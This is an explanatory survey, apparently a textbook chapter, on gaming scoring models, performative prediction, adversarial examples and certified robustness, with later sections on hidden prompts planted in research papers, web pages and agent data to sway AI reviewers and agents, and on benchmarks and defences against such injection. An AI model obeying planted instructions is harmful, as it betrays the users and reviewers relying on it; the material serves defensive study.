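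That rule is the best available against these applicants, but it could still be poor if the price of someone's inputs has little to do with repayment. The assumption about costs is also strong, because under it applicants can pay for top-ups by running down their savings at no net cost. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for costs in general, even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method beat a standard classifier even when they assumed only a little gaming and got the spammers' costs partly wrong.

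### Gaming and improvement

A student who studies for an exam also changes their inputs to get a better result, but learns in the process. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) call a change improvement rather than gaming if it affects the true outcome as well as the decision. For a borrower, finding a better-paid job would be improvement.

Under what conditions can a rule encourage the right kind of effort? *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies people who divide their effort among several activities when the evaluator sees only the resulting features. If people can improve their features by moving effort from an activity the evaluator wants to one the evaluator doesn't want, no rule based on those features will produce the intended behaviour.

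Suppose, for example, that A can add 10 points of savings by spending less for a year, which takes 60 units of effort, or by borrowing the money from a relative for the week in which the lender checks, which takes 5. Whatever weight the lender gives savings, borrowing is then the easier way for A to raise the score. To encourage saving, the lender would have to measure something else, such as the average balance over a year. In *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, a short version of the work, Kleinberg and Raghavan report that if any reasonable rule can induce the intended effort, a linear one can, so a more complicated formula won't solve the lender's problem.

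The lender may also not know which changes are improvements. Perhaps people with higher incomes buy more phone credit, and extra top-ups do nothing for repayment. Or perhaps many borrowers are small traders who lose customers when their phones run out of credit, so more top-ups raise their earnings. Both explanations could fit the lender's records equally well, but buying extra top-ups is gaming if the first is true and improvement if the second is.

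Miller, Milli and Hardt prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. Designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as finding out which features cause the outcome, because any reliable method for doing the first could be used to do the second. The lender could solve its own causal problem by giving free phone credit to randomly chosen borrowers and checking whether they repay more often. Without such knowledge, it may treat every change as gaming and set a needlessly strict rule.

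Later work covers accuracy as well as incentives. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) studies how to keep predictions accurate when the changes people make can alter the outcome, which also requires assumptions about what causes what.

### When a model changes its own data

A lender can change outcomes even if nobody games its model. When it charges someone a higher interest rate because it expects a default, the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the data they are about. Strategic classification is a special case. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, then

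performative risk of θ = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

A test set collected before the lender starts to use the model can't measure this, because it comes from a different distribution.

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk, and it can differ from a stable model.

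Perdomo and colleagues give an example about a biased coin that can be adapted to loans. Suppose half of all borrowers are high-risk and half are low-risk, and that without any predictions, 70% of the high-risk group and 30% of the low-risk group default. The lender predicts a default rate of 50% + θ for the high-risk group and 50% − θ for the low-risk group, and sets interest rates to match. The actual default rates then move θ ÷ 4 further from 50%.

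The lender starts with θ = 20 points, which fits its old data. Using the model raises defaults in the high-risk group to 75%, so retraining gives θ = 25. The next round gives 26.25, and the values settle at 26.7.

| Model in use | Predicted default rate, high-risk group | Actual default rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model (θ = 20) | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable model (θ = 26.7) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
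| Optimum (θ = 40) | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable model is calibrated, while the optimal model is overconfident but has a lower error because its extreme predictions make borrowers' behaviour easier to predict. Those predictions do this partly by pushing more high-risk borrowers into default, so a low performative risk is not evidence that a model is good for the people it scores.

Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

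ε < γ ÷ β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit, γ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters vary, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ ÷ γ, which is less than 1. In the loan example, the distance shrinks to a quarter of its previous value each round.

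If people react too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining can cycle without ever settling. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With each retraining, the prediction switches between 0 and 1, forever. Something similar could happen to a traffic forecast if every driver avoided whichever road it predicted would be busy.

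Under similar conditions, every stable model is close to the optimum when ε is small. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal in general, and they identify cases where a developer can minimise performative risk directly. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory to networks by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. All these results require some knowledge of how people will react, which a lender rarely has before trying a rule.

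### An experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, used real money to measure people's reactions. In Kenya, lending apps score applicants by how they use their phones, and an estimated 27% of adults had such a loan at the time of the study. Gaming was already a problem for these lenders. One swindler used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

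Financial regulations stopped the researchers from lending money themselves, so they paid people according to predictions about them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use. Each week, a participant received one of three offers:

- Control: a flat payment, whatever the participant did.
- Simple challenge: a payment for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.
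- Complex challenge: up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant had some characteristic, such as a high income or above-average intelligence.

The control weeks showed how people normally used their phones, and the simple challenges showed how easily they could change. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by Δ costs ½ × c × Δ², where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. If a rule pays β for each unit, a person gains βΔ − ½cΔ², which is largest when

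Δ = β ÷ c.

Texts were much easier to change than calls. The standard rule for predicting income, fitted to ordinary behaviour, subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. With c at 0.035 for texts and 0.48 for calls, the formula predicts that a typical participant will send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only 1.3 more calls.

If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the researchers could adjust the rule's constant term and lose no accuracy. Errors arise because some people game the rule more than others. Participants at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, points out that such differences can occasionally help. If the people a lender wants also find a behaviour easiest to change,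 their response to the rule makes them easier to identify.

The robust rule takes these reactions into account. It uses the weights that minimise the average of

(true value − constant − β × (normal behaviour + β ÷ c))².

Ordinary regression leaves out β ÷ c. For income, the robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the penalty for outgoing texts from 0.395 to 0.107 cents, and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

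In the complex challenges, the researchers randomly varied the rule and whether participants could see it. Those who could see it also got a calculator that showed what they would earn for different behaviour. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in a week's payment across all the characteristics tested. The error is the difference between what a person was paid and what they should have been paid based on their true characteristic.

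| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Among people who could see the rule, the robust version reduced the error by 11%, which is statistically significant (p = 0.021). The difference when the rule was hidden and the difference for the income challenge alone could both be due to chance. The income challenge had fewer than 100 weekly observations for each published rule.

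This is the best evidence so far that anticipating gaming works outside a simulation, but the rules were weak predictors to begin with, because phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. Each rule used at most three features, and participants had only a week to respond to each challenge. Borrowers who face the same rule for years might find easier ways to game it.

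Measuring costs by experiment is also expensive. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour, and the costs implied by the guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. Rough guesses may still be useful. In simulations in the study's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a published income rule based on the guesses would have an error of $3.64, compared with $3.59 using measured costs and $3.88 for the standard rule. The guesses gave no benefit for intelligence.

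Instead of estimating how hard each feature is to change, a lender could retrain whenever people adapt, or drop the features that are easiest to change. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. When the rule predicted intelligence, retraining eventually did worse than the original rule. In an invented example from the 2020 version, retraining on only the latest data alternated between high and low weights on the same feature, a problem similar to one described in the theory of performative prediction. Dropping the easiest features made the rules harder to game but also removed useful information.

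### Whether to publish the rule

In the Kenyan experiment, publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Publishing the robust rule instead gave an error only 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rule. Secrecy also made the rule harder to game, at least for a week. When participants couldn't see the rule, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could. People paid to look like high earners seem to have guessed wrongly, making fewer calls and sending more texts, although these estimates are imprecise.

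The 2020 version cites a study of the same problem on a larger scale in Colombia, where local officials learned the rule for deciding who qualified for social programmes. The resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

The usual argument for publishing a scoring rule is that it is hard to keep secret. Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, as the swindler with 30 SIM cards did. Secrecy then favors people with the time and money to investigate the rule, while an honest applicant never learns that higher savings would have helped. The European Union's data protection law also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them.

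The Kenyan experiment can't settle whether publication helps gamers more than honest applicants. Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so every change the experiment rewarded was gaming. It measured the harm publication can do but couldn't measure the benefit, which would come from people who respond by becoming better borrowers.

The lending model suggests that whether publication helps gamers depends on the rule. If the lender publishes the original formula, applicants can spend 15 on top-ups to gain 3 points without becoming more likely to repay. If it instead publishes the formula without top-ups (0.7 × income + 0.3 × savings), the cheapest way to gain a point is to earn more, at a cost of about 14. Only people about a point short of the threshold would then find the loan worth the cost, and they would have to raise their real incomes. But if relatives will lend savings at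 0.5 per unit, spending 15 adds 9 points, and publication helps gamers again.

Publishing a rule is therefore likely to help people who game it most when the rule depends on secrecy. Publication is easier to defend when the features are hard to fake and improving them makes repayment more likely, provided that the lender uses the rule it publishes. A lender can try to estimate the damage in advance. The Kenyan researchers' model predicted that publishing the robust rule would increase the error by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% they observed. It was much less accurate for the standard rule, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64.

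Applicants often know only part of a rule, from experience or rumour, and may misunderstand how the features affect one another. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people in this position.

### Text written to sway a language model

Language models now help to rank web pages, screen job applicants and review research papers. Their input is often text that the person being assessed wrote and can change with almost no effort. In strategic classification, a feature that everyone can change without effort can't separate good candidates from bad ones.

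Language models are also vulnerable in a way the lending formula is not, because they may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Planting such a sentence in material that a model will read is called indirect prompt injection. These instructions are obvious to anyone who sees them, unlike the small changes crafted to make an image classifier fail, so people who plant them usually hide them from human readers.

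In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were doing this in papers on the preprint server arXiv. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) used keyword searches to find 18 such papers. Their hidden text ranged from simple demands for a positive review to detailed instructions on how to evaluate the paper. One defence was that the text was a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests, and a trap would work just as well without asking for praise.

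The true number is probably higher than 18. Keyword searches miss unusual wording, and authors could include hidden text while a paper is under review and remove it before publication.

Such instructions can work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises controlled studies in which hidden text led several AI review systems to give higher ratings and report fewer weaknesses. It also describes effective methods that don't use hidden text. In one study, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. In another, papers that AI agents had written without doing any real experiments still received favourable reviews. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) likewise argues that authors can game AI review by revising only the presentation.

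Whether a rewrite counts as gaming depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If a journal wants to know how sound the science is, the extra 0.45 points are an error. If it also cares about clarity, some of those points may reflect a real improvement, if human readers also find the new version clearer. Hidden instructions are a simpler case because they don't help a human reader.

Hidden text aimed at AI systems exists on the wider web but was rare in one large survey. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined the introductory pages of the two million most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found 107 cases, about one for every 19,000 projects. Almost all were in comments that the site never displays. Most hidden text on these pages was harmless. The search covered only concealed text aimed at AI, so it would miss visible self-praise written to influence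 a model. The text it found was also aimed mainly at programming assistants, and hidden text may be more common where a ranking or a job is at stake.

The most direct defence is to give the model only what a person would see. This removes hidden comments and invisible characters, but a website can still send one version of a page to people and another to AI agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) checks for this by comparing what an ordinary browser and AI agents receive. To test the method, the researchers prepared 40 pages in an unaltered version and 36 altered ones, some with text missing and others with added instructions. On real sites, a language model first sorts the passages that only agents receive, each enclosed in markers that label it as untrusted. People then review the suspicious ones.

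Filters can't remove persuasive writing, so anyone who uses a model as a judge has to measure how much it affects the scores. A journal could rewrite the same paper in several ways, leaving the evidence unchanged, and compare the scores. If the scores differ by as much as the gap between accepted and rejected papers, the model's score shouldn't decide the outcome. The journal could also give more weight to things that are hard to fake, such as data and code that an independent person has run.

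## Inputs designed to make a model fail

Applicants usually have to give something up to game a model, such as the money they spend on phone credit. But when a model has thousands of inputs, an attacker who can alter them all may reverse its decision with changes too small for anyone to notice.

### Many small changes

The lending model has only three inputs. If each can change by up to 2 points, the score can move by at most 2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 2. That would get applicant A approved, but only through three changes that a loan officer could see.

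Now take a linear image classifier with 10,000 inputs that run from 0 to 1, each with a weight of size 0.01. An attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. The score rises by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1,

although no single change is visible. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01. This explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The effect grows with the number of inputs, while the largest single change stays the same.

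In a neural network, the gradient of the loss with respect to each input takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method calculates it once and moves every input by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss:

altered input = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x).

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits readable. The error rate of a linear model trained to tell 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network trained on all ten digits was wrong on 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

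Linearity only partly explains why altered inputs fool deep networks. Many deep networks are made of a huge number of linear pieces, and the linear explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they usually don't, and that moving in the direction of the attack crosses more pieces than moving in a random direction.

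### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training replaces the usual loss with the worst loss that an attacker could cause. It chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average of

max over allowed changes δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y).

Adversarial training is a minimax problem, because the attacker tries to maximise the loss that the developer tries to minimise. In practice, training alternates between searching for the change to each example that most increases the current model's loss and adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples.

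For a linear model, the most harmful change to the inputs is easy to calculate. If an attacker can change each of the lending model's inputs by 2 points, they can reverse the decision for any score from 48 to just under 52.

In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training reduced a network's error on digits altered to cause mistakes from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left the error at 86–90%, so the training had to include the harmful changes themselves. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

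Nobody can find the exact worst change to an input for a large network, so developers train and test against the best attack they have. A model that withstands that attack may still fail against a stronger one, as many published defences have.

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each colour value could change by up to 8 levels out of 255. The best classifiers are close to 100% accurate on the unaltered images.

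### Comparing the model's errors with people's

When a model fails on such an input, it helps to ask whether people get it wrong too. If they don't, the failure suggests that the model uses a feature people don't use, or lacks one they do. If they do, people and the model may share a weakness, or the input may no longer have a clear answer.

Bartoldson and colleagues checked the images that had fooled their best model and estimated that people would classify only about 90% of attacked images correctly, because some attacks had changed what the picture seemed to show. So perhaps 10 of the 26 percentage points between the model's accuracy and 100% reflect errors that people would make too.

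Images altered to fool a model can also mislead people. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool a group of neural networks, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made people more likely to choose the networks' wrong answer. Turning the added pattern upside down weakened the effect, so reduced image quality alone doesn't explain it.

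Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two copies of a picture, each altered towards a different class, and asked a question such as which one looked more like a cat. People could take as long as they liked. Their choices matched those predicted from the networks' responses more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

These are slight preferences in a forced choice, and people with time to look still recognise what the picture shows. But the results suggest that human vision also picks up information in at least some of the patterns that mislead networks, and that people give it much less weight than networks do.

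### Fragile features and blind spots

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these patterns are real features of the data. It calls a feature useful if it correlates with the right answer, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed change to the input. A fragile feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor a robust feature over an equally useful fragile one.

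To test this, they built a training set in which only fragile features pointed to the labels:

1. Take an image, such as a cat, and choose another class, such as "dog".
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a dog.
3. Label it "dog". To a person it looks like a cat with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on such images and test it on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

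In one version, the new class was random. In another, the old class determined the new one, so every cat was labelled "dog", for example. The table gives the new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

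The last row is the most convincing. A network that had learned from the visible shapes would call real cats "dogs" and get almost everything wrong. The network tested was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned patterns that people can't see and that also occur in ordinary photographs.

Fragile features also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another trained separately, since both can learn the same patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on such features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

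In one objection, Gabriel Goh showed that some visible features leak into the version with random classes and account for a small part of its accuracy. This doesn't affect the other version, where visible features point to the wrong class. In another, Preetum Nakkiran constructed altered images that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on them can't learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

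*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests whether fragile features are useful outside the setting in which Ilyas and colleagues found them. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them by other methods, such as training without labels. The paper reports that fragile features do poorly with these other methods.

Another explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that small artificial models became easier to fool as superposition increased, and that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. But the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict. Nobody has yet shown that superposition is the main cause in large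 networks.

Different inputs can fool a model for different reasons. If an altered image also fools separately trained networks, it probably exploits a pattern in the data, and retraining with another random seed won't help. If it fools only one network, it more likely exploits a flaw specific to that network.

### A guaranteed radius

Certified robustness means a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's answer. The method that first worked for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for it. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most likely answers have probabilities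 p₁ and p₂, the answer can't change within a radius of

R = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof for two classes considers the worst classifier that would still give the top answer to 90% of the noisy copies. This classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the change has length d, even this classifier gives the same answer with probability Φ(1.28 − d ÷ 0.5), which is 75% at d = 0.3 and 50% at d = 0.64, where the majority can switch. The proof makes no assumptions about how the original classifier works.

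The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing 10,000 inputs by 0.01 each gives a distance of 1, so a radius of 0.64 doesn't cover the invisible attack on the linear model. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 0.64 spread evenly over all the values alters each by less than half a brightness level. The guarantee doesn't show that the answer is right, and it doesn't cover an object seen from another angle or even a photograph shifted by a few pixels, because these can change many values by a lot.

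Developers must also estimate the probabilities by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the top answer and the developer wants 99.9% confidence, the radius shrinks to about 0.55. More noise can increase the radius but makes the classifier less accurate. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified the right answer for 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and for 37% at a radius of 1. By 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had raised the share at 0.5 to 71% by using a second model to remove the noise before classification.

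### Weak opponents of superhuman Go programs

A model that is far better than any person at a task can still be made to fail. The board game Go is a good test of this because the best programs are superhuman and an attacker can only make legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source program. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo, even though it played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

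The opponent won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect. The same strategy beat other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. This is a clear case of an input that defeats a model but not a person, since even beginners can learn to defend against it.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to KataGo's training games. In the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained an attacker and then retrained KataGo against it. In the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. They then trained new opponents against each program.

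| Program | Positions searched per move | Games lost to a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on more attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move. *Beyond the Board* reports that the December 2023 version's losses fell from 65% to 27% when its search increased to 65,536 positions.

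The program retrained for nine rounds won most of its games against every earlier attacker, but it lost 81% of games to a new attacker when the program searched 512 positions per move. Training the new attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program. When the program searched 4,096 positions per move, the same attacker won 4% of games.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The variations look almost the same to a person, but KataGo's defences against one version often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs still don't represent ring shapes as a general feature, despite many training examples in which a ring decided the game. So an excellent average record doesn't show that a model has learned every concept its task requires.

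### Instructions hidden in an agent's data

A language-model agent may come across hidden instructions in anything it retrieves during a task, as AI reviewers have in research papers. Ordinary software usually keeps commands separate from data, but a language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the retrieved text as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part came from, but only training teaches the model to treat an instruction in an email differently from one from the user. OpenAI compares these hidden instructions to phishing.

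*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the American and British governments' AI testing institutes and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the model take, so real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt.

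Newer models do better on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from such competitions. The table, from Anthropic's September 2026 results, gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

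The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Small rates still matter because attacks are easy to repeat. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, a malicious email sent to 1,000 inboxes would succeed once on average.

A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%, less than half the later figure. By the later test, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, which probably explains most of the difference. The article also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 web browsing tests.

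Fable 5.1 did much worse against an attacker that could adapt. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, compared with only 7 scenarios for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely know the exact setting or get so many tries.

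*INFUSE* (2026), an academic benchmark, reports less favourable results for the field as a whole. Agents were compromised in 19.6% of attacked runs when a language model judged the outcomes, and in 15.4% when simpler automatic checks were used. GPT-5's rate was 26.3%, compared with 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

The main defence inside the model is adversarial training. Developers first define an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above anything in retrieved text. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains models to follow it. One model learns to write attacks while others learn to resist them. The defending models receive a reward only if they resist the attack and complete the user's task, so they can't earn it by refusing everything.

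An attacker trained against a single defender tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so Wallace and colleagues trained theirs against many. Retraining in Go had a similar problem, because it covered too few kinds of attack. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the resulting attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on types of task left out of its training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. The attacker succeeded less than 4% of the time in the competition's scenarios, which were also new to it.

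OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further progress with the same approach. In the company's own tests, resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 476. Because OpenAI used related automated attackers for training and testing, these figures are weaker evidence of resistance to new kinds of attack.

Other defences work outside the model. Anthropic's products scan retrieved text for likely instructions before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier can block dangerous actions. In the coding test, the scan alone cut Fable 5.1's failures from 9.26% to 2.05% of attempts, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of 40 scenarios.

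Developers can also limit what a successful attack can do. Anthropic points out that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. If a lender's agent reads applicants' documents but can only send a summary to a loan officer, a hidden instruction might distort the summary, but it couldn't make the agent pay out a loan.

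## Whether explanations inform or mislead people

Experiments since 2018 have mostly found that explanations do much less than expected to help people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In some experiments, explanations did harm. A loan officer who sees how a lending model reached a score of 48, for example, may make decisions that are little better than those of an officer who sees only the number.

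### Apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, all participants who had the model's help saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each and the same predictions. Their conditions differed only in whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether they could see its weights.

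For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people with an eight-feature model whose weights were hidden, although on average everyone would have done better by copying the model.

One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted a price that was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The number of features seemed to make little difference to how well people caught the error. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

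The effect disappeared under two conditions. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing any model, and those who saw the weights corrected the mistake as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, some participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights made only the participants without the warning worse at correcting the model.

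Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. If so, a lender can avoid the harm by asking the loan officer for a judgement before showing the score, and by using one of the checks on a model's domain to flag people like applicant B, whose income of 20 and top-ups of 80 are an unusual combination. The participants were members of the public working with one kind of model, so loan officers may behave differently.

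### Students and data scientists

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. They compared five kinds: LIME's weights, a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction, a series of edits that reverses it, a similar known case, and a combination of all four. Thirty-two students with some training in computing or statistics gave 2,166 responses about film reviews and census records.

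In one test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and predicted its output on new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and answered the same questions again. The model was wrong on half of the inputs in this test, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the right answer. In the other test, students predicted how the model would respond to an altered version of an input, before and after seeing an explanation of its original prediction.

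LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%. The similar case raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points. No other improvement was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance, so even these two results are tentative. The LIME result does, however, fit Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that LIME sometimes predicted a model's behaviour well on tabular data.

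The students' ratings were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. The combination had some of the highest ratings but improved accuracy on the census records by only 0.3 points. On film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A company therefore learns little about whether its explanations work by asking users whether they like them.

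Professionals have similar trouble. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a dataset with six planted problems, a trained model and one of two tools. One tool was SHAP, and the other displayed a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Four of the 11 noticed the problem. One who didn't said of the spike: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

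On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it no less ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants rated it favourably.

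### What an explanation adds to the advice

Many studies compare people who receive explained advice from an AI system with people who receive no advice at all. This mixes up the value of the explanation with the value of the advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, separated them in a meta-analysis of 27 articles. The results are standardised differences,

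(average performance with explanations − average performance without) ÷ (standard deviation of performance).

| Comparison | Standardised difference |
|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 |
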